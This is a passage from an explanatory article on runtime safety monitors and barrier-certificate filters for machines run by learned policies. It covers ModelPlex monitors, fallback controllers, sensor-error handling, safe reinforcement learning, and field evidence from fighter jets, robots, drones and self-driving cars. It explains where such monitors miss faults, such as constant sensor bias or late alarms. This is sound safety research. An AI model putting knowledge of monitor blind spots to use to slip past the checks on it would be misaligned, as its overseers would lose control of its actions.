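An angry letter in response to the article, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, accused Fetzer of misrepresenting the field, which had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Paulson (2025) replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. He adds that E = mc² is also a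 mathematical theorem, yet it has dramatic effects in the real world.

Despite the tone of the debate, both sides accept that a proof about a model needs separate evidence about the physical system. Paulson's example doesn't remove that need, because physicists trust E = mc² for its experimental support as well as its derivation.

The objection is less discouraging given a distinction by Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Scientists look for a model that fits the thing they are studying, while engineers often try to build a thing that fits the model. If a chip computes 2 + 2 = 5, engineers throw away the chip instead of revising arithmetic. Manufacturers make chips fit their models so reliably that programmers can usually ignore the physics.

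Some parts of a car can also be made to match their model. A manufacturer can specify how quickly the brakes respond, test every unit and replace those that fail. But it can't control ice on the road or the driver in the next lane, so the model has to match how they actually behave. A barrier certificate for a car depends on both kinds of model. If the brakes don't match theirs, they may need repair, but if the ice or the other driver doesn't, the car may need a new model.

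### Comparing each step with the model

Smith also mentions that a robot reaching for a wheel on a conveyor belt can test its model by using cameras or force sensors to check whether the wheel was where the model predicted. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) proves a theorem about this kind of feedback.

Mitsch and Platzer model the system as a loop in which the controller chooses a command and the plant then moves for at most T seconds before the next choice. The model may allow any command that meets a stated condition. A proof made beforehand establishes an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start, implies safety and remains true after every pass through the loop. Mitsch and Platzer prove their invariants in a logic for such systems, but they note that other verification methods would also work. The condition h ≥ 0 from a barrier certificate can serve as the invariant if its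 proof covers the loop, including the time between commands.

It might seem enough to monitor h and raise an alarm when it becomes negative. By then the machine has already left its safe set, and the proof says nothing about what the controller can do from there. ModelPlex instead checks whether the machine is moving as the model allows, using three monitors:

- The *model monitor* compares the last two observed states and checks whether the model has any run that leads from the first to the second.
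- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the actuators. If the verified model would not allow that command in the present state, a fallback command replaces it.
- The *prediction monitor* also checks each command in advance, but it allows for a bounded difference between the plant and the model. The command passes only if every motion within that bound preserves the invariant until the next check.

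The main theorem is that if the machine starts in a permitted state and every pair of consecutive observations passes the model monitor's check, then every observed state is safe. This holds because each passing pair corresponds to a run of the model, and joining these runs gives one run from the start to the present. The earlier safety proof covers all runs of the model, including this one.

This theorem applies only to states the machine has already reached. To cover the next moment, or states between observations, Mitsch and Platzer need the prediction monitor and its bound. They say that no guarantee would be possible if the plant could be infinitely far off the model. With the monitors, the safety argument no longer has to assume that the model is right for as long as the machine runs, but it still assumes that the sensors are right and that the plant stays within the bound until the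 next check.

The designers of such a monitor also don't have to list the possible causes of trouble. A monitor that checked whether the objects over Greenland were moving like missiles might have rejected the moon even if its designers had never thought of it.

The monitors also need little computation while running, because a theorem prover has already reduced the question of whether the model has such a run to ordinary arithmetic on the two states. For cruise control, the controller monitor has 78 arithmetic and logical operations, and the prover produced it in 3.3 seconds. The monitor's code could still contain a bug. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes VeriPhy, a system that addresses this by extending the chain of proofs from the model to the executable program.

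*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) compares ModelPlex with the Simplex architecture, which also switches to a backup controller when necessary. ModelPlex differs mainly in that it derives its monitors from the verified model with a proof, and checks the plant's behaviour as well as the controller's.

### A braking car

Take again the car at distance D from a stationary obstacle, with speed v and braking of B = 8 m/s² on a dry road. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², and the controller runs every T = 0.1 seconds. The invariant is the stopping-distance condition:

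D ≥ v²/(2B).

The controller may always brake fully. It may choose another acceleration a only if the car could still stop after one period of it:

D ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2B).

This adapts an inequality for a train from *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The first two terms are the distance covered in one period, and the third is the stopping distance from the new speed.

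Suppose a learned policy outputs a = 2 m/s² when the car is moving at 20 m/s and the obstacle is 30 m away. The condition requires 27.5 m, so the controller monitor passes the command. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 20.2 m/s and the obstacle is 27.99 m away. If the policy outputs the same acceleration again, the condition requires 28.04 m, so the monitor rejects the command and brakes fully. According to the model, the car stops after 25.5 m, 2.5 m short of the obstacle.

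The model monitor checks whether the car really moves this way. If D⁺ and v⁺ are the next observed distance and speed after a time t, they must satisfy

D⁺ = D − vt − at²/2 and v⁺ = v + at.

After 0.1 seconds of full braking, the speed should be 19.4 m/s. On the wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², its speed is 19.8 m/s, and the monitor raises an alarm at the first opportunity. But the car needs another 49 m to stop and has only 26 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 49 km/h.

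The monitor has met the guarantee in its theorem. The car's observed position is still 26 m from the obstacle, and its motion has departed from the model for the first time. On this road, a command to brake gently at 2 m/s² produces 2 m/s², as it would on a dry road. The wet surface makes a difference only when the car needs to brake at more than 4 m/s², which may be in an emergency.

The prediction monitor helps with smaller errors. If the actual acceleration may differ from the commanded one by up to 1 m/s² during the next period, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 27.8 m of free distance instead of 27.5 m before it may accelerate. The extra 0.3 m covers one period of error and assumes that the car can then brake at 8 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 7 m/s² all the way to a standstill, the stopping distance grows by 3.6 m and the extra 0.3 m is not enough.

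To cover a persistent error, the designer has to include it in the verified model. Mitsch and Platzer do this for expected disturbances, so that only unexpected ones set off the alarm. If the model allows full braking to produce any deceleration from 6 to 8 m/s², the required distance at 20 m/s rises to 33.3 m. The monitor then raises no alarm at 6 m/s² but does at 4. A robust barrier function involves the same trade-off, but here the machine can also detect when the disturbance exceeds the modeled range.

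### Noise, drift and constant errors

Real sensors are never exact, so a monitor that required exact equality would constantly raise false alarms. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) adapts the checks to sensors with a known maximum error Δ. The monitor checks whether some pair of true states, each within Δ of its measurement, fits the model. The controller has to maintain the invariant for every true state consistent with the measurement.

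Checking each pair of consecutive readings separately is not enough. If the speed sensor is accurate to 0.25 m/s, the change between two readings can differ from the model's prediction by up to 0.5 m/s without triggering an alarm. On the wet road, each period of full braking produces a difference of only 0.4 m/s. If the readings happen to be exact, the speed check can fail to raise an alarm before the car crashes. The distance readings may not help either, since the unexpected motion in one period is only about 2 cm.

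Mitsch and Platzer show that the unexplained drift in this version can reach 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. They fix this with a *rolling estimate*, which carries forward the range of true values that fits all measurements so far. On the wet road, the difference from the first reading grows to 0.8 m/s after two periods of braking. Sensor error can explain only 0.5 m/s, so the alarm comes after 0.2 seconds.

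A constant error is harder to detect. If a radar adds 3 m to every distance, the measured distance still falls by the right amount at each step. Every pair of readings therefore fits the model, and no number of readings from that radar would reveal the error. With this error, the car in the dry-road example would hit the obstacle at about 10 km/h instead of stopping with 2.5 m to spare.

The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the sensors are *non-faulty*, meaning that their errors never exceed Δ. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which combines several sensors, to detect faults and correct outliers. Comparing the radar with a camera could expose the 3 m error, unless both are wrong in the same way. If a neural network estimates the state from images, the assumption is as hard to establish as the perception bounds discussed earlier. A monitor that gets its state from that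 network cannot show that the network's errors stay within Δ.

### The fallback has to work when the model doesn't

If the controller monitor rejects a command, the machine discards the command before it has any physical effect. A model check, however, fails only after the unexpected motion has happened, and Mitsch and Platzer stress that a physical system cannot go back in time and try something else.

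Their 2016 simulation of a water tank shows both cases. The controller sets the flow every two seconds and must keep the level between 0 and 1. At four seconds it commands too much inflow. The controller monitor detects this before the command takes effect, and the fallback drains the tank instead. From twelve seconds, an unexpected inflow raises the level by an extra 0.05 per second. The model monitor detects this at fourteen seconds, when it next runs, and the fallback again keeps the level safe.

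By then the disturbance had added 0.1 to the level. A disturbance ten times as strong would have added 1, the full range of the tank, before the next check. The fallback succeeded because the unexpected inflow was small enough for draining to overcome easily. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that the size of the disturbance mattered.

Their 2018 paper proves that after a rejected command, the fallback keeps the invariant if the plant follows the model. After a failed model check, it proves only that the fallback would have kept the machine safe if it had started before the step that went wrong and the plant had then behaved as modelled. Neither condition holds on the wet road, because the alarm comes after the step and the road stays wet.

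A good fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on the part of the model that has failed. Full braking is a poor response to weak tyre grip because it depends on that grip, and the car was already braking fully when the alarm came. A drone with a failing motor might release a parachute, which works without motors but needs enough height to open. In general, a machine must keep enough distance, height or time in reserve for the fallback to work under worse conditions than the normal controller assumes. A backup controller verified only on the original model doesn't meet this requirement.

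A fallback that works most of the time can still greatly improve the safety guarantee. If it keeps the machine safe after 99% of model errors, the guarantee calculated earlier for an hour of control rises from 70% to 99.6%. But the 99% has to come from tests or from a proof on a broader model, since the original proof doesn't apply after the alarm.

### Learning which model is right

A learning system can try to recover after an alarm instead of stopping. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018), the policy learns by trial and error but may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. If the model monitor detects a violation, the policy stops optimising for its task and tries to learn a way back to states that the model describes. Hamilton explains that when no action is provably safe, the policy may choose any action. This may be sensible,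 since doing nothing could be worse, but there is no safety proof for what the policy does until the system returns to those states.

A year later, *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) proposed starting with several models, each with a verified controller condition and its own monitor. The machine takes only actions that are safe under every remaining model, and it discards any model that an observation contradicts. If one of the original models is accurate, the machine never discards it, so every action is safe under that model.

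For the car, the candidate models might have maximum braking rates of 4, 6 and 8 m/s². At first the car has to allow for the weakest, so it needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s. It can then test its brakes while the road ahead is clear. Braking fully for a tenth of a second reduces its speed by 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 m/s, depending on which model is right. If the speed drops by 0.8 m/s, the car discards the other two models and needs only 25 m.

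Fulton and Platzer include a version that deliberately seeks out experiments that would expose wrong models, provided that the experiments are safe under every remaining model. They prove that the wrong models are eventually eliminated if each of them always has a safe action that would expose it. This deals with the most troubling feature of the wet-road crash, where the car learned about its brakes only when it needed them.

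In simulated cruise control with an unknown factor multiplying the acceleration, the method had no safety violations over 1,000 training episodes and 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method. The factor stayed constant within each episode and the true model was assumed to be among the candidates, so the experiments matched the theorem's conditions.

Conditions on real roads can change more often. If the car discards the 4 m/s² model after a test on dry asphalt, that model stays discarded when the car reaches a wet stretch. In another experiment, Fulton and Platzer restore the full set of models when the car moves from one subtask to the next, but this works only if the system recognises when conditions may have changed.

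The published algorithm allows an action if it is safe under every remaining model, so when no models remain, it allows every action. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that one model is accurate. A machine needs an explicit rule for it, and the obvious one is to run the fallback.

Feng and colleagues replace the list of models with bounds that tighten as data come in. In one of their examples, a train's actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. The software estimates a lower bound on θ and an upper bound on φ from noisy measurements. It can then count on a braking rate of at least

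(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

With B = 8, bounds of 0.5 and 0 guarantee a braking rate of 4 m/s². If later measurements improve the bounds to 0.9 and 0.2, the guaranteed rate rises to 7 m/s² and the required stopping distance shrinks. The proof covers all these cases in advance, so the software doesn't need a new proof when a bound changes. Because the measurements are noisy, the result is a probability of staying safe.

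This method can get more information from gentle manoeuvres than a list of separate models can, because it assumes a straight-line relation between command and response. On the wet road, gentle braking fits θ = 1 and φ = 0 perfectly, so the software would predict nearly 8 m/s² from full braking, but the tyres can deliver only 4. The designer would have to choose a model in which grip has a limit, and then the gentle-braking data would no longer justify the shorter distance.

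Feng and colleagues can also handle some conditions that vary during a run. For a train on a track of unknown slope, they assume a Lipschitz constant for the slope's effect, so the bound from a measurement loosens as the train moves away from where it was taken. This assumption suits a railway, where gradients change gradually, better than a road with patches of ice.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

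The monitors above compare motion with a model. Another kind of detector compares an input, such as a camera image, with a network's training data. It scores how unusual each image looks, for example by measuring its distance from the nearest training images in the network's internal representation, and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

A detector that flags unusual images can warn earlier than the model monitor. It might respond to the shine of a wet road before the car brakes, whereas the monitor can respond only after the tyres have produced less braking force than the model predicts. But how unusual an image looks is not a reliable measure of danger. The detector could raise an alarm at a new shop front and miss clear ice, which can look like dry asphalt.

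The false alarm rate is fairly easy to control. An engineer can collect familiar images that were not used in training, rank their scores and set the threshold by conformal prediction. If the threshold allows 1% false alarms and the camera takes 10 images a second, the car will have about 360 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one an hour requires a rate of 1 in 36,000, and therefore at least 35,999 calibration images. An hour of video contains that many frames, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they provide much less information than the same number of independent images.

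Missed alarms are a worse problem because nobody can calibrate a detector for unseen conditions. A detector that catches 95% of foggy images in a test may catch a much smaller share of images with glare or an adversarial patch. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms also makes misses more likely.

The model monitor has a clear advantage over an unfamiliar-input detector, which doesn't guarantee that the cases it misses are safe. If the monitor's sensors meet their specification, it raises no alarm while the machine follows the model, and it misses a departure only when the measurements can't distinguish it from motion the model permits. The proof also covers these missed departures if the system uses the rolling estimate and a controller that allows for measurement error.

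The two kinds of check would work best with different responses. Suppose an unfamiliar condition occurs once in 100 hours and the detector gives one false alarm an hour. At least 99% of its alarms are false, and a car that made an emergency stop for each one would itself be dangerous. The detector could instead make the car slow down and increase its following distance. A false alarm then delays the car slightly, and a true one gives the fallback more room if the model monitor later finds that the brakes are weak.

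## What is the record of safety filters on real machines?

The safety filter with the longest public record supervises human pilots. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has flown on American F-16 fighters since 2014 and pulls the aircraft up when it is about to hit the ground. There is much less evidence from machines with learned policies. Most of it comes from laboratories, few experiments have more than ten runs per setting, and several have no published run count.

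### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, overloaded or unconscious. Such crashes cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

According to *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014), the F-16's system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull it up.

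The hard part is choosing when to take over. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees and 200 m/s, and needs 1.5 seconds to roll upright. It loses 212 m during the roll. If it then pulls up with a centripetal acceleration of 40 m/s², it follows an arc with a radius of 1,000 m and loses another 293 m before it is level, for a total of 505 m. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) describes the ideal as a last-second manoeuvre, in which the recovery path comes close to a safety buffer above the terrain without entering it. Over flat ground, the system would take over when the aircraft's height above the ground was 505 m plus the buffer.

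Auto GCAS works like the backup-set method, except that a pilot takes the place of the policy and control switches all at once, as in the Simplex architecture. There is no published barrier certificate for Auto GCAS, so the evidence for its safety comes from flight tests and service rather than an invariance theorem. The 2025 paper proposes a version that uses a barrier function.

The designers also accepted that the system would miss some crashes. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The requirements in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) forbid a recovery during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a supporting subsystem has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, an override that makes sense for a trained human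 but not for a learned policy.

The Air Force Research Laboratory credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, but the manufacturer's is probably newer. Popular Science reported that the saves include two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. In one case, the software took over at about 2,600 feet.

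No official count of unwanted activations appears to be public. The closest available figure comes from a former member of an Air Force test squadron, quoted by Fighter Sweep, who remembered three "nuisance flyups" in 1,000 flying hours. Even if those hours were typical, three events are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per 1,000 hours. According to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the trajectory predictions and altitude buffers since 2010 to reduce such activations and widen the protection.

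The saves are good evidence because an unconscious pilot in a dive would almost certainly have died, and nobody chose the conditions to suit the software. However, calculating how reliable Auto GCAS is would also require a count of the crashes it failed to prevent. Air Combat Command recounts that Colonel Pete Mapes, who reviewed the program in 2003, found a similar gap in an earlier study, whose accident data did not include the flying hours needed to calculate a rate. The laboratory's own estimate is that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes it is designed to prevent.

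Auto GCAS also works under unusually favourable conditions. The terrain doesn't move, it is mapped before take-off, and engineers know how an F-16 responds to a pull-up. A robot among people has none of these advantages. The system has since been extended to other aircraft with similar advantages. The F-35 received it in 2019, and the US Navy is about to install it on its F/A-18E/F and EA-18 jets, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

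### Fighter jets with machine-learned pilots

The US Air Force modified the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16, so that other software can fly it. In a program run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, learned policies flew it in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. The policies had trained in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The dogfights began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

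The aircraft always had safeguards besides the learned pilot. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors over 200 limits to keep the aircraft within a safe range. FlightGlobal notes that a safety pilot is always aboard, and ADBR reports that this person could take control if required.

Breaking Defense (2024) reported that DARPA said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. DARPA's program manager declined to say who won the dogfights because the results are classified. ADBR quoted an official who said the flights had no major issues but differed in some ways from the simulations.

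These flights show that a learned policy can fly a fighter at close quarters inside a layered safety system. They are much weaker evidence about the policy's own reliability, because DARPA's statement covers the policy, the safety trips and the pilots together. The team also sometimes revised the flight software within a day, so the 21 flights did not test one fixed system. Even if they had, 21 flights without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of 13% per flight.

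*AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a later test in which the AI locked onto targets itself, a task human operators had done in 2024. In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that a policy trained in simulation had flown missile-evasion manoeuvres on the same aircraft, according to Army Recognition. The work most relevant to barrier certificates is *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), which puts control barrier functions on the X-62 VISTA.

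### Humanoids

A common way to control a humanoid is with a learned policy that turns a reference motion, such as a recording of a person, into joint commands. A filter can correct either the reference before it reaches the policy or the joint commands that come out. *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026) tests both options on a Unitree G1 with two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, without retraining them.

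In one task the reference motion makes the robot's arms collide with each other. In the other, the robot makes a karate chop towards a table that its hand must not touch. Each method had 100 simulated trials per task, with the motion played at between half and twice its normal speed. These are the averages for TWIST2:

| Filter | Time in violation, arms | Time in violation, chop | Deepest violation, chop |
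| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.6% | 20.6% | 424 mm |
| On the reference motion | 8.5% | 12.6% | 100 mm |
| On the joint commands | 0.35% | 0.28% | 0.09 mm |
| On both | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02 mm |

Correcting only the reference leaves large violations because the policy overshoots it. As the theory predicts, filtering the joint commands works far better because the filtered commands go directly to the motors, but it is still not perfect. Both filters include slack, so the safety guarantee is not strict even in simulation.

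On the physical robot, the filter on the joint commands allowed small violations during fast chops. The paper attributes the difference from simulation to delays, noisy measurements, friction and inaccurate masses. Using both filters worked better because the corrected reference is less demanding. The paper gives no count of the hardware runs, so the numbers in the table are from simulation.

*SHIELD* (2025) applies the filter to a G1's walking commands. The filter's simple model assumes the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity, and a neural network learns how far the real motion departs from that assumption. The tests used two walking controllers, and about six minutes of walking data for each was enough to train the network. The robot then had to walk past fixed obstacles under both controllers.

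Without a filter, the planned path led to collisions or scrapes. With an ordinary barrier filter, the robot either hit the obstacle or moved so cautiously that it took almost twice as long, because the filter's model was wrong. With the learned correction, the robot passed without contact. But again the paper doesn't report the number of hardware trials, and the theorem covers one obstacle, while some experiments had several.

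Two other humanoid tests are demonstrations. The experiments on the robot TOCABI in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* included a real mass error, since the robot weighed 102 kg but was modeled at 96 kg. *FAITH* (2026) runs a learned filter on a G1 surrounded by boxes, and states that the hardware results are qualitative and that learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee.

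### Legged robots on slippery ground and under attack from balls

Yamaguchi, Bena and colleagues (2026), in *Layered Safety*, rolled balls at a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot the size of a dog, and compared three filters. The real-time filter is an ordinary barrier filter with an extra term for tracking errors. The predictive filter plans a short path ahead. The two-stage filter plans first and then passes the plan through the real-time filter. The success rates suggest ten trials per setting:

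| Test | Real-time | Predictive | Two-stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ball at 1 m/s | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| One ball at 1.5 m/s | 30% | 60% | 100% |
| Two balls at 1 m/s | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Three balls at 1.5 m/s | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| G1 humanoid, one yoga ball at 1.1 m/s | 100% | 60% | 100% |

The real-time filter tends to make the robot back away from a ball instead of stepping aside. Its model puts no limit on the robot's speed, so the filter can command a retreat faster than the robot can move, and the ball hits the robot. The theorem of Yamaguchi and colleagues assumes that the robot tracks its velocity commands accurately, which it fails to do when the ball is fast.

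The two-stage filter made failure less likely but did not prevent it in some of the harder tests. There were no unfiltered runs for comparison. The result also depended on good mapping. Simply projecting the sensor readings onto a map marked 11% of the cells a moving ball occupied, while the full method marked 98%.

*Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) reports another test, in which a Go2 had to travel at 1 m/s along a sideways-sloping ramp covered with slippery plates, staying within a course 3 m long and 1 m wide. The robot consistently slid over the edge of the safe set, both without a filter and with an ordinary barrier filter. The ordinary filter did not account for disturbances, so it did not correct for the slope until the robot was already sliding.

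The researchers then recorded 5,000 steps of motion on the ramp and built a filter that allows for the measured disturbances. It succeeded in four of five runs. This is an improvement, but that result is compatible with a true success rate between 28% and 99%. The data also came from the test course itself, which is the easiest case for a statistical bound.

The guarantee also applies to each step separately, so it weakens quickly over many steps. In simulation, Mestres and colleagues set it at 90% per step, which guarantees only a 12% chance of staying safe for 20 steps. The simulated robot stayed safe much more often than that.

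*Shield-Loco* (2026) tests a safety filter on a Go2 robot that walks with a learned gait among small objects it must not step on. The filter simulates the next few footsteps and changes them if it predicts a collision. In simulation, it caused fewer contacts than a barrier filter that modelled the robot as a simple wheeled vehicle. When the filter looked eight footsteps ahead instead of four, the average number of contacts rose from about 31 to between 40 and 43, because the plans were out of date by the time they were ready. All the hardware runs succeeded, but the paper does not report how many there were and claims no guarantee.

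### Drones

*High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the largest hardware test of a learned policy with a barrier filter among these recent examples. A neural network flies a drone using a depth camera, and the filter corrects its acceleration to avoid the nearest obstacle point. The drone flew each of four indoor courses ten times at each of three speeds, for a total of 120 flights. It failed once at 5 m/s and three times at 7 m/s, all on the two most cluttered courses.

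The comparison without the filter is only in simulation, with 400 trials at each speed:

| Target speed | Success without filter | Success with filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 m/s | 84.5% | 88.75% |
| 5 m/s | 94% | 100% |
| 7 m/s | 52.25% | 75% |
| 9 m/s | 37.25% | 47.5% |

The filter helped most at 7 m/s, but at 9 m/s over half the flights failed even with it. Flights counted as failures if the drone collided or got stuck, so not all of them were crashes. Still, the paper describes the filter as moving commands into a provably safe set, and these results show that such a proof guarantees little when the filter considers only the nearest visible point.

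Training a policy to imitate filtered behaviour is one way to avoid running a filter. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tries this with groups of three and five small drones. In a tight layout, two drones touched in a central opening. They had tracked their commands properly, so the contact came from the policy.

Drones with ordinary controllers provide some further evidence about the barrier functions themselves. In *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a drone made three flights among nine obstacles without a collision, and the barrier function h never became negative. Motion capture tracked the drone at 240 Hz, which removed most of the perception problem.

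With less help, h often becomes negative. In one of the three runs in *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026), h briefly fell below zero as the drone came within 0.25 m of an obstacle, closer than the 0.35 m the filter was meant to maintain. The drone's radius is 0.22 m, so it cleared the obstacle by 3 cm. Some runs in that experiment ended early because the battery ran low or an operator stepped in when the drone got too close. *Safe Quadrotor Navigation using Composite Control Barrier Functions* (2025) reports similar small violations and calls them expected on a real system.

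The same happened to a ground robot in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. Its h became slightly negative, but the robot did not collide with anything because the designers had enlarged the obstacles beforehand. In these cases the theorem's conclusion was false, and the padding kept the machine safe. The padding therefore deserves as much attention as the proof.

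### Distance rules for cars

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, is the best-known attempt to use a formal safety rule in commercial cars. Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published it in 2017. It aims to express five unwritten rules of driving mathematically: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can without causing another.

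For the first rule, suppose the leader brakes as hard as possible. The follower may keep accelerating for a reaction time ρ before it brakes. The smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_L²/(2B),

or zero if this is negative. Here v and v_L are the speeds of the follower and the leader, a is the follower's greatest acceleration during the reaction time, b is the least braking it will then apply, and B is the hardest the leader can brake. The first three terms are the distance the follower covers before it stops, and the last is the leader's stopping distance.

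If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b = 4 and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 40.4 m. Raising b to 6 reduces this to 22 m. But if ice limits the follower's braking to 3 m/s², the gap must be 58.8 m, so neither of the earlier gaps is enough. The rule therefore depends on the assumed braking figures, as the stopping-distance condition did.

RSS is also meant to determine who is to blame for a crash. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* presents it as a way to define "dangerous situations" and "proper response" precisely. A car that follows the rules should not cause a crash if other drivers stay within the assumed limits, but a reckless driver can still hit it.

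Mobileye says that RSS is the basis of its self-driving cars' driving policy. It also says that the car supplier Valeo agreed to collaborate on safety standards around RSS, and that an Arizona research institute had used RSS as the basis for proposed safety measures. Mobileye's *AV Safety* reports that in May 2026 the inspection company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach for cars that drive themselves under defined conditions. This is evidence of adoption and careful process, but it doesn't provide a crash rate and can't show how often real drivers and roads stay within the assumptions behind RSS.

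Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses crash statistics to argue that its cars are safe. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, by the company's own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. This figure includes crashes from causes that nobody thought to put in a model. None of the robot experiments described here has nearly as much data.

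In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the state's motor vehicle department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It says the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

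The low crash rate is compatible with the freeway ban. Freeway construction zones presumably make up a tiny share of the 270 million miles, so poor performance there would barely change the average. A distance rule might not have helped either, because a car can enter a closed lane while keeping the required gap to every other vehicle.

### Why a few good runs cannot confirm a worst-case claim

The table compares the main machines, including the truck and the Segway from earlier experiments. It leaves out the microgrid, which existed only in simulation.

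| Machine | Guarantee claimed | Main premises | Test and outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| F-16 with Auto GCAS | No published certificate | Map, position and predicted recovery are accurate | In service since 2014; official count of 12 pilots saved |
| X-62A with learned pilots | Monitored flight limits, no published certificate | The limits cover the dangers; a pilot can take over in time | 21 flights with changing software; no breach of flight norms reported |
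| Humanoid, karate chop | Hand stays off the table, softened by slack | Contacts, masses and friction are right | Small violations with the joint filter alone; better with both; runs not counted |
| Humanoid, walking | Limited chance of leaving the safe set | Learned motion errors are right; one obstacle | No contact, where the ordinary filter hit the obstacle or was very slow; runs not counted |
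| Quadruped, rolling balls | Stays clear of obstacles | Robot tracks its velocity commands accurately | Two-stage filter succeeded in 80–100% of trials |
| Quadruped, slippery ramp | Stays on course with a chosen probability | Future slips resemble recorded ones | 4 of 5 runs; ordinary filter failed consistently |
| Drone in clutter | Stays clear of the nearest obstacle | Camera sees the obstacle; drone can accelerate as told | 116 of 120 flights succeeded |
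| Truck | Gap stays above a lowered limit | Acceleration error is at most 4.5 m/s² | Original limit held in every run for 5 of 9 settings |
| Segway | Stops before the line | Position error is at most 0.4 m | Robust filter held; ordinary filter crossed |
| Cars using RSS | Car does not cause certain crashes | Reaction times and braking stay within assumed limits | Certified safety approach; not a crash rate |
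| Waymo taxis | None; a statistical comparison | Future driving resembles past driving | 82% fewer injury crashes; later barred from California freeways |

A barrier theorem covers every starting state in the set and every disturbance in the range, while a run tests one starting state and one sequence of disturbances. Ten clean runs out of ten are compatible with a failure rate of 26% in the same conditions, and three out of three with 63%. More clean runs would lower these figures but could not prove that failure is impossible. A combination of gusts and sensor errors that occurs once in ten million runs would probably not appear in a million.

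The test conditions matter even more than the success rates. The fast drone completed all ten real flights with one obstacle moving at 0.5 m/s. In simulation, with many moving obstacles, it succeeded in only 64 of 100 trials, mainly because some obstacles approached from its blind spots. Someone who saw only the real flights could easily conclude that the filter handles moving obstacles.

Failures are more informative than successes. If the theorem is correct and the machine leaves the safe set even once, at least one premise was false. The slippery ramp showed that the assumption of no disturbance was false, and the fast balls showed that a speed limit was missing. A safe run does not establish that the premises are true, because padding or luck can keep a machine safe even when one of them is false.

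Hardware experiments could therefore provide much more evidence if researchers measured whether the proof's assumptions held during every run. For the quadruped, they could record the largest difference between the commanded and actual velocity and compare it with the error that the proof allows. They could also vary the angle, timing and speed of the balls to try to make the robot fail. Ten runs in which this search found no failure and every measured error stayed well within its bound would be much stronger evidence than ten runs in which the robot was merely not hit.

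## What part do these certificates play in proposals for guaranteed safe AI?

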